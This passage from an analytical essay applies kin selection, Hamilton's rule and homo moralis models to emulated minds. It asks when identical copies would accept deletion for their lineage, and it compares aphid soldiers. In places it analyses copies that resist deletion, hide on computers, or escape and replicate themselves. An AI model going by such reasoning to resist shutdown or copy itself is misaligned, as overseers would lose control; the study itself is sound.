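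Resetting copies would keep their values the same, but Hanson objects that a lineage of short-lived copies gives up specialisation. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task, and he sees no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind.

Hanson sees a similar pattern in nature and in business, where winning systems often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. Values are better integrated within one brain than across a family or a species, and within a firm than across a nation. This is reasonable evidence that sharing values gets harder with size, but weaker evidence about emulations, because no firm has ever been staffed by copies of one employee or been able to reset its workers each evening to a state it had already tested. Hanson allows for part of this difference. He expects training to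 have a natural efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained emulation do all the work in some range of tasks, and he thinks these copies would coordinate a bit better as a result. He sees no reason to expect much more coordination beyond that range.

Bostrom argued that a superorganism could specialise by starting from one versatile person and training some copies in accounting and others in electrical engineering, which would give it diverse skills, though not diverse talents. It could also draw on several originals, because its members need to be committed to a common goal, and common descent is only one way of achieving that. Wei Dai argued, however, that a lineage that gives each task to the emulation best at it ends up with workers whose values differ. He concluded that superorganisms of emulations would probably stay smaller than those made from an AGI whose copies could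 specialise and keep their goals.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a model that helps to show how much turns on this. In their illustrative economy, a firm has *m* workers with competence *L* and an average coordination score *y*, which covers both how well they communicate and how far their incentives agree. The formula for output per worker reduces to

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1).

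The middle factor is the gain from dividing work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor reflects the burden of having more colleagues, and it falls with size whenever *y* is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−*y*) − 1. Competence does not affect this size. The model's coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and its writers the reverse, so a firm of coders has a competence of 1.8 and an evenly mixed firm has 5. The first row below gives the values for human specialists in the model, and the other rows apply the same formula to higher coordination scores.

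| Coordination score | Best size of firm | Output per worker, coders only | Output per worker, coders and writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 9.7 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Rises with size | Rises with size |

Even if shared goals raise the score, a firm of 174 identical coders who coordinate almost perfectly produces less per worker than six ordinary specialists with complementary skills, which is Hanson's complaint about copies of a single mind. But if copies trained separately as coders and writers kept the higher score, they would produce more per worker than either group, as Bostrom hoped. The best firm size would still depend on how close to 1 the score gets. A rise from 0.75 to 0.90 makes the best firm nearly three times as large, but that is still only 16 workers. A larger firm always produces more per worker only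 if the score exceeds 1, and even then limited demand for its product can cap its growth.

Imas and colleagues call their formula somewhat ad hoc and present its results as consequences of assumptions, not as forecasts. They think AI agents might eventually pass the threshold, since copies of a single model can share their complete working state and pursue a common objective, but they think current agents coordinate fairly poorly. The score depends on communication and attention as well as motives, so copies with identical goals could still score below 1.

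Some pressures towards larger firms have little to do with shared goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a firm's agents generate training data as they work, and the firm can copy the resulting improvements to all of them. Other pressures favour smaller firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a firm expands when directing work internally costs less than buying it on the market. It predicts that if AI makes the cost of coordination depend on the amount of work done instead of the number of connections between the parts, many small specialised agents could share out work that now needs a large organisation. The tools that let a lineage verify its own copies might also make contracts between strangers easy to verify. Contracts would then replace some uses of shared goals, even as shared goals became easier to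 produce.

If Hanson is right that shared goals stop adding an advantage beyond a few thousand copies, no lineage is likely to grow into a world power simply because its members agree. But Shulman's other conclusion, that superorganisms would make up most of the emulation population, does not require any of them to be large. Ten thousand rival lineages of a thousand devoted copies each would fulfil it. To refute it, Hanson needs his other argument, that contracts can secure nearly all the same gains among copies who still care about their own survival. That argument is weakest when a copy has lived long enough to mind being deleted.

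## When does kin selection favour sacrifice among identical copies?

When a contract cannot make a copy accept deletion, a lineage needs copies that accept it willingly. The question is whether competition would produce them. Biologists explain similar sacrifices among animals mainly by kin selection, in which a trait spreads because its carriers help relatives who are likely to carry it too. The theory includes a formula that can be used to check when the same reasoning holds for copies.

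### Counting the carriers

Selection depends on how many copies there are afterwards, not on how much the town values its flood barrier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if B and C both keep running at half speed, neither finishes the design, but each earns enough from small jobs to run for another week. If C accepts deletion, B finishes, and the fee pays for 2.5 copies of B the following week. C's deletion removes one copy, and B has 1.5 more copies than it would otherwise have had, so the cost c is 1 and the benefit b is 1.5.

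To see whether readiness to accept deletion becomes commoner, let p be the share of all emulations that have this trait, and let r be the relatedness between helper and recipient. The recipient has the trait with probability r + (1 − r)p. With probability r it shares the trait with the helper, and otherwise it has the same chance as anybody else. Suppose too that the number of computers is fixed. After the deletion there are b − c more copies than before, so that many emulations elsewhere lose their places. If the losers are a random sample of the population, a share p of them have the trait. The number of carriers therefore changes by

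b[r + (1 − r)p] − c − p(b − c) = (1 − p)(rb − c).

As long as some individuals lack the trait, 1 − p is positive, so the trait spreads if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, reached the same result by a similar calculation for organisms that reproduce sexually. He divided each effect on a relative into a fraction r, which falls on replicas of the helper's own genes, and a remainder, which falls on other genes in the proportions the population already has. The remainder can slow the change in gene frequencies but cannot reverse it. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so in his model anybody would die to save three brothers but not one. A gene that helped its carriers' siblings would also spread at exactly half the rate of one that gave the same advantage to the carriers themselves.

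For exact copies in a varied population, r is 1 and the rule becomes b > c. Selection favours any sacrifice that gains the lineage more copies than it loses. C's deletion meets this condition, since b is 1.5 and c is 1. It would fail if B and C were ordinary siblings, because r would be 0.5 and rb would be 0.75, which is less than c.

*The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* notes that because relatedness cannot exceed 1, Hamilton's rule, as usually interpreted, rules out any sacrifice that takes more from the actor than it gives the recipients. A lineage whose members deleted two copies to save one would shrink, however closely their goals agreed. Hamilton pointed out that selection would neither oppose nor promote a one-for-one transfer between clones. Deleting a copy to start an identical one on the same computer is such a transfer, so it helps the lineage only if the new copy earns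 more, like the accountant restarted from her best state.

The cost, c, can also be close to zero. Hamilton (1964) argued in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* that an animal that has finished reproducing cannot lose any future offspring by being generous, so even slight relatedness to its neighbours is enough to favour generosity. One of Hanson's spurs is in a similar position if nobody will ever save its state. It will leave no copies whether or not it resists its ending at six o'clock, so c is zero. If the spur has a real chance of escaping and copying itself, c is the number of copies it could expect to leave.

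Biologists still dispute how much Hamilton's rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the rule's most general version defines b and c by statistical regression and holds for every case of natural selection, including those where r is 0. Because this version always holds, it is useful for accounting but doesn't by itself predict anything. The calculation above instead fixes b and c in advance and assumes that they simply add up, so it may be wrong where, say, two sacrifices together achieve much more than twice as much as one. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* offers some reassurance, reporting that Hamilton's original rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve among robots, even though several of its usual assumptions did not hold.

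### Which likeness counts

B and C are alike in millions of ways, but nearly all of them are irrelevant to the calculation. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that what matters is relatedness at the locus, the place in the genome that controls the trait. Biologists usually don't know where that is, so they use an average over the whole genome. This normally works well because relatives who share one gene tend to share others in about the same proportion.

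An emulation's readiness to be deleted presumably depends on many connections in the simulated brain, not a single locus, so it makes sense to measure relatedness between copies by whether they share the disposition itself. Members of Bostrom's specialised superorganism can therefore keep a relatedness of 1 for this trait while diverging in almost every other way. Conversely, if C keeps all of B's memories and skills but comes to refuse deletion, its relatedness to B for this trait is zero.

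Hamilton made this point about new mutations. All other individuals, even members of the same clone, have zero relatedness to the mutant at the changed locus. By his rule, selection favours taking from a relative if the taker gains more than r times what the relative loses. Suppose a copy hides on a computer that its lineage needs, and thereby gains one copy while its siblings lose ten. If all its siblings had the same habit, r would be 1 and selection would act against hiding. If the habit is new, r is 0 and selection favours it.

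Hamilton argued that free-living asexual organisms look less selfless than he predicted for clones because a selfish mutation has an immediate advantage, which weakens only later, as more of its victims carry it too. He calculated how slowly mutation erodes relatedness in a clone. If a gene has a one in 100,000 chance of changing at each division, the descendants of one cell need tens of thousands of generations to become as distantly related at that gene as full siblings. A bacterium dividing every twenty minutes would take more than a year. Emulations might lose their relatedness much sooner, because an hour's experience changes a mind in many places, while most cell divisions leave any given gene unchanged. Regular resets would stop the changes from building up.

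Relatedness is also relative to the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the common formula

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄),

where Q is the probability that helper and recipient carry the same version of the gene and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. Suppose that two emulations of different but like-minded volunteers have a 95% chance of matching in their readiness to be deleted. If two strangers match only half the time, the volunteers' relatedness is 0.9. If strangers match 90% of the time, it is 0.5, though the volunteers are no less alike than before. Exact copies match with certainty, so their relatedness stays at 1 as long as the population varies at all. Once everybody is the same clone, Q and Q̄ are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In the earlier calculation, 1 − p becomes zero, and C's deletion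 can no longer make the trait any commoner.

Relatedness here depends on sharing the trait, so emulations with no common ancestor could in principle be highly related. Hamilton imagined genes that let their carriers recognise and help one another, and thought this would greatly extend the limits of altruism, though no individual would come to value another's fitness above its own. Such recognition requires a reliable sign of the trait. Animals seldom have one, but two lineages of emulations might if they let each other run tests on their saved states.

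### Who loses when the lineage grows

So far, the emulations that lose their places have been a random sample of the population. They may instead be the helper's own relatives. Let a be the helper's relatedness to those who lose out. Each loser then has the trait with probability a + (1 − a)p instead of p, and the sum comes to

(1 − p)[rb − c − a(b − c)].

Readiness to be deleted spreads if the part in square brackets is positive. The first two terms are Hamilton's rule as before. The last term subtracts the relatives that the b − c additional copies displace. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* gives a rule of similar form, which includes the ordinary terms and a "kin competition cost" that grows with the difference between benefit and cost.

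For exact copies, r = 1, so the bracket simplifies to (b − c)(1 − a). C's deletion still removes one copy and adds one and a half, but its effect on the trait depends on where the extra half copy runs.

| Whose computers the extra copies take | a | (b − c)(1 − a), with b = 1.5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' only | 0 | 0.5 |
| The lineage's own, four times in five | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The lineage's own only | 1 | 0 |

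In the last row, B's additional copies replace other copies that are just as ready to be deleted. The lineage does more work with its computers but has no more members than before.

The value of a is the helper's average relatedness to everyone who might be the loser, which is how *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* calculates it for animals living in local groups. With probability m, the loser comes from another group and has a relatedness of zero. Otherwise it comes from the helper's own group, and may be the helper itself, the recipient or another neighbour. If the whole group consists of exact copies, each of these has a relatedness of 1, so a = 1 − m. The middle row of the table shows a lineage that takes one computer in five from outsiders (m = 0.2).

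Hamilton expected generosity to be most common in species whose members seldom move far from where they were born, because their neighbours would be relatives. But relatives who live together also compete with each other. If those who lose out are exactly as related to the helper as those who gain, a equals r, and the condition becomes −c(1 − r), which no longer includes the benefit. This is a loss for ordinary relatives and zero for exact copies. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that in the simplest model of a population whose members stay near home, competition between relatives exactly cancels the advantage of helping them. *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, by West, Pen and Griffin, gives male fig wasps as an extreme example, because their competition for mates is so severe that it cancels any selection for altruism towards relatives.

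Taylor's result holds under restrictive assumptions, and *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* describes models that relax them. Several have close counterparts among copies. Altruism can spread if groups can grow or move into empty sites, and a lineage does something similar when it expands onto newly built computers. The newcomers displace nobody, but they reduce everyone else's share, which has the same effect as displacing others at random. Altruism can also spread if relatives leave home together, because they keep helping one another while competing with strangers. The same would happen if an operator moved a whole team of copies to a new data centre. Dormancy also helps, because an organism that waits for better conditions avoids competing with its relatives now, and a copy's saved state can be stored on a disk for years.

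### The experiment with bacteria

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules called siderophores, which bind iron that cells could not otherwise absorb. Nearby cells can use this iron even if they make no siderophores. Ashleigh Griffin and colleagues used this in 2004 to test the effect of relatedness (described in West, Diggle and colleagues, *The Social Lives of Microbes*, 2007). When each strain grew separately and iron was scarce, the strain that made siderophores did better than a mutant that did not. Where iron was plentiful, the mutant did better, because making the molecules uses resources. In a mixed population short of iron, the mutant could benefit from its neighbours' siderophores without making any.

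Griffin and colleagues varied relatedness by founding groups of bacteria with either one clone or two. Producers outcompeted the mutant only in the single-clone groups, where relatedness was relatively high. In those groups, producers shared their iron with other producers, and mutants had no producers to exploit.

The experiment also varied the scale of competition, which depends on how each new round of growth is started. Pooling all the tubes and sampling the mixture lets a tube full of producers, which has grown thickly, contribute more cells than a tube full of mutants. Taking the same number of cells from every tube removes this advantage, so producers compete only with their neighbours in the tube. The bacteria evolved lower siderophore production when competition was more local, and relatedness then had less effect, as expected if *a* weakens the advantage that *r* provides.

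This is good evidence for the direction of both effects, since the experimenters set relatedness and the scale of competition themselves, but weaker evidence for their size elsewhere. Later genome sequencing found that the non-producing strain in most such experiments had other mutations, which may explain some of its success or failure. Relatedness can also stop affecting cooperation when others share the benefits. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, showed with a simple model that relatedness within a species has less influence on cooperation if other species can use the public good.

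Leakage would matter for emulations too. Suppose a thousand copies accept deletion in training experiments, and the resulting method works on any brain. Rivals who learn it get part of the benefit, but their relatedness to the deleted copies is zero. If b is 1.5 and c is 1, the lineage must keep more than two thirds of the benefit for Hamilton's rule to hold. Shulman's idiosyncratic training methods would meet this condition more easily, since they keep the benefit among relatives.

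### The same sum, divided between groups

Another way of doing the calculation makes it easier to see where selection acts. It starts from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* uses to derive a general form of Hamilton's rule. In words, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between having the trait and leaving descendants, divided by the average number of descendants. If the population lives in groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

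average fitness × change in frequency = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

The between-group part is positive if groups with more willing members grow faster. The within-group part is negative if willing members leave fewer copies than the unwilling members in their group.

Suppose 200 emulations work in two offices of 100, and 100 of the 200 are willing to make sacrifices for their office. An unwilling emulation with no willing colleagues leaves one copy in the next round. Being willing lowers that number by 0.2. Everyone in an office, willing or not, gains 0.5 times the office's share of willing members. In the first arrangement, 80% of one office is willing and 20% of the other. In the second, each office runs copies of a single saved state, so one office is entirely willing and the other entirely unwilling.

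| | Offices 80% and 20% willing | Offices 100% and 0% willing |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness within an office | 0.36 | 1 |
| Between-office part | +0.027 | +0.075 |
| Within-office part | −0.032 | 0 |
| Willing share next round, if offices compete for computers | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Willing share next round, if each office always has 100 computers | 47.2% | 50.0% |

Hamilton's rule gives the same result as the partition. Relatedness here is averaged over the whole office, including the helper, and equals the share of total variation that lies between offices. In the mixed offices, relatedness times benefit is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, just below the cost of 0.2, so willingness declines slightly. In the uniform offices, relatedness is 1, so the benefit counts in full and willingness spreads. The within-office part of the partition is zero there because selection needs differences between members, and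 there are none.

Giving each office a fixed number of computers removes selection between offices, since a productive office can no longer grow. The share of willing copies then falls to 47.2% in the mixed offices, where only selection against willingness remains, and stays at 50% in the uniform offices, where there is no selection left. Hamilton noted in 1964 that selection slows when a population splits into small batches that each divide a fixed local pool of resources, because the fitter members of a batch lose part of their advantage by competing with one another.

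### Markets, budgets and caps

Shulman's market has the conditions that favour sacrifice. Lineages bid against one another for the same computers, so a lineage that gains by deleting copies grows mostly at the expense of strangers. The advantage shrinks as the lineage succeeds. While the trait is rare, each deletion like C's adds about half a carrier to the population. Once nine emulations in ten carry the trait, each deletion adds only a twentieth of a carrier, because most of those who lose their places are carriers themselves. If one lineage held every computer, this kind of selection would no longer keep its members willing to sacrifice themselves. They might well stay willing for a long time, but resets, testing and training would have to maintain that willingness in place of competition.

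Selection doesn't favour sacrifice in this way when a lineage has a fixed budget. Suppose a firm allots 1,000 computers to copies of the accountant and 1,000 to copies of a rival bookkeeper. The accountant's copies accept deletion and produce more from the same machines, but they never run on more than 1,000, so their willingness to be deleted doesn't spread. The firm still has good reason to prefer them, and may give them some of the bookkeeper's computers at the next annual review. Selection between the lineages would then resume, with each round lasting a year instead of a day.

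The firm might also select for willingness directly, by choosing its templates from copies that accepted deletion calmly and discarding the saved states of those that protested. This would spread the trait even with a fixed budget, but it would not be kin selection. West and colleagues distinguish help that is favoured because it benefits relatives from help that is favoured because it benefits the helper, for instance through a reward for cooperating. A calm copy whose saved state becomes the next template has more descendants than if it had protested, so in evolutionary terms it has not made a sacrifice. Copies bred in this way might obey the firm without being any more willing to give way to one another.

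Because selection for sacrifice depends on the scale of competition, the limit on copying that Hanson described would also have to apply to each lineage separately. Under a cap on the total number of emulations, every lineage would still compete with strangers for the permitted places, and selection would favour sacrifice as strongly as before. A fixed quota for each lineage would make its members compete only with one another, so a would be 1 and selection between lineages for readiness to be deleted would stop. The government would have to enforce the quotas strictly and stop lineages from trading them, since trade would restore competition between lineages.

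## Which goals would selection leave the copies with?

The calculations so far count the copies that step aside and those that replace them. They leave out why a copy steps aside, which matters for predicting what a successful lineage will do next. The economist Ingela Alger, in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), treats preferences as the immediate cause of behaviour and natural selection as the ultimate one. Selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce, so copies whose motives differ but always lead to the same behaviour leave equally many descendants.

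C could have any of four motives for accepting deletion. It might care about B's welfare. It might want the lineage to be as large as possible. It might want something outside the lineage, such as flood barriers for towns. Or it might be selfish but reason that B, having the same mind, will make the same choice, so either both are willing to be deleted or neither is. The table shows what C would do under each motive in four situations.

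| What C cares about | Agrees to a fair draw over who goes | Goes after losing the draw | Makes new copies that would pay their way but hate their lives | Accepts deletion to build a barrier for a town that cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other copies' welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The lineage's size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flood barriers | Yes | Yes | If they help to build barriers | Yes |
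| Itself, expecting B to do as it does | Yes | No | If it gains by it | No |

The selfish copy's reasoning works only while B and C are in the same position. Once C has lost the draw, B has no matching decision to make, so C gains nothing by assuming that B will imitate it. C would go only if it judged the whole plan as it looked before the draw and then kept to it. Selection would favour copies that did this, because a pair that keeps to the plan ends up with more copies.

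Theodore Bergstrom similarly observes in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors* (2009) that the many versions of the Golden Rule in philosophy and religion sound alike but rest on different principles and sometimes recommend different actions.

### The rule that resists newcomers

The best-known attempt to work out which motive selection favours is *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013). It models a large population whose members meet in pairs. Each individual acts on its own preferences, knowing how common each type of preference is but not which type its partner has. The payoffs determine which preferences spread.

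The result depends on a number σ, the index of assortativity. It measures how much likelier the carriers of a rare preference are to meet one another than other individuals are to meet them. It is 0 if partners meet at random, one half for full siblings, and 1 for copies that deal only with their own lineage. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when one's partner does y, the stable preference is to maximise

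(1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x).

The first term is the individual's payoff, given what its partner does. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does.

To see why this preference is stable, suppose that the residents all do y and a few newcomers do x. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so its average payoff is the expression above. If the residents already choose the action that maximises this payoff, no newcomer can earn more by acting differently.

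Alger and Weibull call an individual with such preferences *homo moralis*. At σ = 0 it is purely selfish. At σ = 1 only the second term is left, and the individual does whatever would be best if everybody did it, a rule they trace to Immanuel Kant. An altruist instead adds a fraction of its partner's actual payoff to its own, so it has to consider what its partner is doing.

*Homo Moralis* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, shows the effect of σ with a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and if only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 7. Under the paper's formula, strangers never cooperate, full siblings cooperate two-thirds of the time, and clones always cooperate.

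The stable weight can differ between kinds of interaction. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market, if people meet others like themselves more often in the family than in the market. An accountant's copy that works with its own lineage in the morning and bargains with strangers in the afternoon would face the same two pressures. Even perfect cooperation within a lineage would therefore give outsiders no reason to expect generous treatment.

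The result also assumes that partners can't see each other's preferences, which may be wrong for emulations that undergo the tests Shulman describes. Alger shows why this matters with two strangers fishing in the same lake. If each cares only about its own payoff, each makes an effort of 4 and gets 16. If one is spiteful, and subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own when deciding what to do, it raises its effort to 4.52, and the other, knowing this, cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful one then gets 16.02 and the other about 15. But where partners' efforts reinforce each other, visible altruism has the advantage. So if rival lineages could read each other's values, selection might make them spiteful towards one another in some markets and friendly in others.

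Emulations could also choose their partners. *Homo moralis* is matched with partners by chance, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models individuals who choose partners using visible labels. In every stable outcome of that model, individuals pair only with others who share their label. A lineage's name could be such a label, and σ would then be high because copies prefer to pair with one another. The preferences that survive in that model also mix self-interest with a moral concern, but they differ from those of *homo moralis*.

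### Sisters, stags and hares

Bergstrom had already found a rule of this kind for relatives in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings* (1995). The 1993 working paper begins with the case closest to copies, a species in which each mother has two daughters without mating and the daughters inherit her behaviour exactly. A mutant might do well by exploiting her sister, but her daughters will then exploit each other. The line that lasts has the behaviour that works best when both sisters adopt it. In a species with two sexes, a rare gene in one sibling has an even chance of being in the other, so each sibling acts as though the other would imitate it half the time.

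This rule gives the same answer as Hamilton's if costs and benefits simply add together, but it can give a different one when the effect of one sibling's action depends on what the other does.

Bergstrom shows this with Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare instead. Suppose a hare is worth 1, the stag is worth 3 to each hunter, and the hunters are siblings in a population where everybody chases hares. Siblings who follow Hamilton's rule count each other's catch at half the value of their own. They keep chasing hares, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing and doesn't help his brother. But a mutant gene for staying at one's post would spread, because half the time the brother has it too and they catch the stag.

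The same arithmetic applies to clones, even if each cares about the other as much as about itself. Two such clones who both chase hares get 2 between them. If only one switches to the stag, they get 1, so neither has a reason to switch, although they would get 6 if both did. Clones who follow the Kantian rule compare 6 with 2 and hunt the stag. Copies who care about one another can therefore still get stuck with the worse outcome.

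### One of two must go

The Kantian rule helps in the stag hunt because both hunters should do the same thing. In deletion, the copies should often do different things, with one being deleted and the other staying.

Suppose a computer is working out the flood barrier's design and will miss the deadline unless it gets one more machine. B and C each occupy one, and either can hand it over by accepting deletion. A second deletion would be a waste. If the design is finished on time, four extra copies are started, two from B's saved state and two from C's. Each deletion removes one copy.

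If B and C cannot communicate and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is to go with the same probability p. The design fails only if both stay, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The lineage's average gain is

4[1 − (1 − p)²] − 2p = 6p − 4p²,

which is highest at p = 0.75. Using the formula for *homo moralis*, we can compare this with what less closely related pairs would do.

| How B and C decide | Probability that each goes | Average gain to the pair |
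|---|---|---|
| Each counts only copies made from its own saved state (σ = 0) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Each weighs the case in which both act alike by one half (σ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| Each follows the Kantian rule (σ = 1) | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| A signal tells them which one goes | 1 for one, 0 for the other | 3.00 |

Replacing selfish copies with perfect Kantians raises the average gain by 0.25, and telling the Kantians which of them should be deleted raises it by another 0.75. Without that signal, both are deleted 56% of the time and neither is deleted 6% of the time. Kantians without the signal would do worse if one copy had to survive to finish the design, as in the original flood barrier case, because a second deletion would then ruin the project. Each copy's best probability of being deleted would fall to 0.375 and the average gain to 1.125, but with the signal the average gain would still be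 3.

Exact copies might not manage even this. Two copies restarted from the same state, with identical software and inputs, could draw the same random number. They would then either both go or both stay, and the best they could do is both go, for a gain of 2.

The signal can be trivial, such as a serial number, as long as both copies know whether the lower or the higher number goes. Alger and Weibull discuss a similar game, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which a random assignment of roles raises the pair's total payoff to 3. Two opposite conventions work equally well, so Kantian reasoning alone does not determine which to use. A can easily solve this by settling the convention before the fork, since both copies will remember it.

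The example also shows where altruists do better than Kantians. Suppose C learns that B has decided to go. An altruistic C stays, and the lineage gains 3. A strict Kantian follows its rule whatever B does, so it goes three times in four, and the average gain is 2.25. Rubinstein's example has the same feature, and Alger and Weibull accept that a Kantian visitor to a country where everyone makes the same choice can be less welcome than a selfish one.

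Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023) that such differences undermine the claim that selection favors Kantians over altruists. Under the 2013 definition, a preference is stable if it beats every rare rival in every equilibrium, a situation in which nobody would gain by changing what they do. If there is no equilibrium, the preference automatically counts as stable. Akdeniz and colleagues found that this happens in a game where two people contribute to a common good and one person's contribution can largely replace the other's.

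They then closed the loophole in two ways. In the first, *homo moralis* asks what would happen if both partners chose the same definite contribution, and altruists earn more than it does whenever the two types behave differently. In the second, it asks what would happen if both used the same lottery. Altruists can then no longer displace it, but every equilibrium among such moralists is also an equilibrium among altruists. The deletion game fits the second version. If B goes with probability 0.75, a C that cares only about the total expects 2.25 whether it goes or stays, so it has no reason to depart from the Kantian's choice. An earlier paper by the same critics, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, concludes that if any preference is stable when individuals may use lotteries, its carriers behave like altruists.

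The stag hunt still counts in the Kantians' favour, because altruists can settle into an equilibrium that Kantians would leave. But I would not expect selection to reliably produce one character rather than the other. The models' predictions agree much better about behaviour than about character. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that in symmetric social dilemmas, when like meets like often enough, selection produces the same cooperation as if each party acted for the other's benefit.

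### What the goal is about

In all these models, payoffs stand for descendants, so a lineage does well if its members act as though they wanted more copies, whether or not they do. Alger and Weibull prove that some newcomer can displace any type that settles on different behaviour from *homo moralis* with the right weight, but they do not rule out types that behave the same way for other reasons. Although their models don't include causes such as flood barriers, the same reasoning suggests that a cause can survive if pursuing it happens to yield as many copies as any available alternative.

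A lineage's shared cause can easily pay for itself for a while. Towns buy flood barriers, so a lineage devoted to building them earns money by pursuing its cause. Devotion may also save money. If it saves the lineage $50 a day on contracts and guards, and the lineage spends $30 a day on barriers for towns that can't pay, the lineage grows faster than a rival whose members have to be watched. If it spent $60 a day, it would grow more slowly than the rival.

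Even at $30, the barrier builders are vulnerable to a third lineage whose members are just as loyal but devoted to the lineage's own prosperity. This lineage saves the $50 and gives nothing away. If it grows by 10% in each cycle and the barrier builders grow by 9%, then from an equal start it will be 2.5 times as large after 100 cycles and 96 times as large after 500. With three-week cycles, that takes about 6 years and 29 years. Selection against the cause would be slow, and its strength would depend on whether anybody had produced the more selfish variant.

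A patient lineage could avoid the loss by postponing its charity. If its members care about how many barriers there will eventually be, they can reinvest everything now, grow at the full 10%, and build barriers for poor towns once growth has slowed. Selection would not act against this goal, but it would not preserve it either, because a member that forgot about the barriers and simply liked growth would behave the same way for years and leave as many descendants as the others. The lineage would have to preserve the goal by testing and resetting copies, and it would find out whether that had worked only when the time came to spend the money.

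The other three motives would come under pressure too. Copies that care about one another's welfare won't make miserable copies, so they are outcompeted wherever miserable copies earn enough to cover their costs. Wanting a large lineage is closer to what selection favors, though Hanson expected lineages that multiply too eagerly to lose out eventually. The selfish copy's reasoning weakens after the fork, because the more B and C differ, the less reason either has to expect the other to decide as it does. A shared devotion to barriers does not depend on that similarity, so it could keep copies cooperating even after years apart.

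Bergstrom points out that in a constant environment, selection for preferences can't be distinguished from selection for fixed actions, since both lead to the same behaviour. If conditions change, individuals that can choose their actions have an advantage over those that repeat a fixed one. Changing conditions would also make the four motives lead to different behaviour. As long as towns pay for barriers, a lineage that loves barriers and one that loves growth may do identical work. If the towns stop paying, the first keeps building barriers until it can no longer afford its computers, while the second switches to preparing tax returns.

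## Do clonal organisms and copied programs evolve to sacrifice for one another?

Some animals live among genetic copies of themselves. Aphids, which are small sap-sucking insects, can give birth without mating to daughters that have the same genes as their mother. If no aphids move in from outside, all the descendants of one female form a clone and have a relatedness of 1. In most species these sisters only feed side by side, but in a few, some of them fight for the colony and die without having young.

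One such species lives on bamboo in Taiwan. According to a news item from the University of Cambridge, its soldiers have thickened forelegs like a scorpion's and sharp horns on their heads, and they roam the colony killing predators such as hoverfly larvae. They don't feed and never moult into the second stage of an aphid's life, so they cannot reproduce. Other species live inside galls, hollow growths that the aphids induce on plants. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* describes how soldiers of *Nipponaphis monzeni* repair their gall by bursting their own bodies to release a sticky plaster and embedding themselves in it. These sacrifices happen without legal or contractual enforcement, and presumably without the aphids having any views about personal identity.

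### Soldiers that stop fighting away from home

Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001), in *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies*, studied a gall-living aphid species whose youngest members defend the colony. By late August, an average of 41% of the young aphids in a gall had come from other galls and were unrelated to their hosts. The researchers put fruit fly larvae into the galls, which the aphids attack in the same way as their real enemies. The intruders did not join in the defence.

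This comparison is more informative than one between species, which might differ in many other ways. The residents and intruders belong to the same species, are at the same life stage and live in the same gall, so the main difference between them is whether their neighbours share their genes.

The intruders may benefit their own clone by leaving it. A cramped gall may hold hundreds more young soldiers than it has room to raise. The clone loses little when a soldier that could not have grown up at home leaves, and it gains descendants if she reproduces in another clone's gall. The equivalent among emulations would be a lineage whose surplus copies moved onto a rival's computers, where they multiplied under the protection of the rival's guards. Copies could do this while remaining perfectly loyal to their lineage, and that loyalty may even encourage it.

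Clones also mix in the colonies of bamboo aphids. The Cambridge researchers found this both in the species with sterile soldiers and in another bamboo aphid that has none, but the colonies with soldiers were genetically more uniform. A soldier moving around its colony would therefore very probably meet a clone-mate, while a defender in the other species would be much more likely to protect members of a different clone. A comparison of two species can't show whether uniform colonies led to soldiers or whether something else, such as larger and longer-lived colonies, favoured both.

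### Where clones make no sacrifices

High relatedness among clones is not enough for aphids to evolve soldiers. *Patrolling and Cleaning*, a study of one social aphid, reports that about 80 of more than 5,100 aphid species are social, or 1.6%. All of them belong to two subfamilies. Most of the other species also reproduce by cloning for at least part of the year, yet they lack soldiers.

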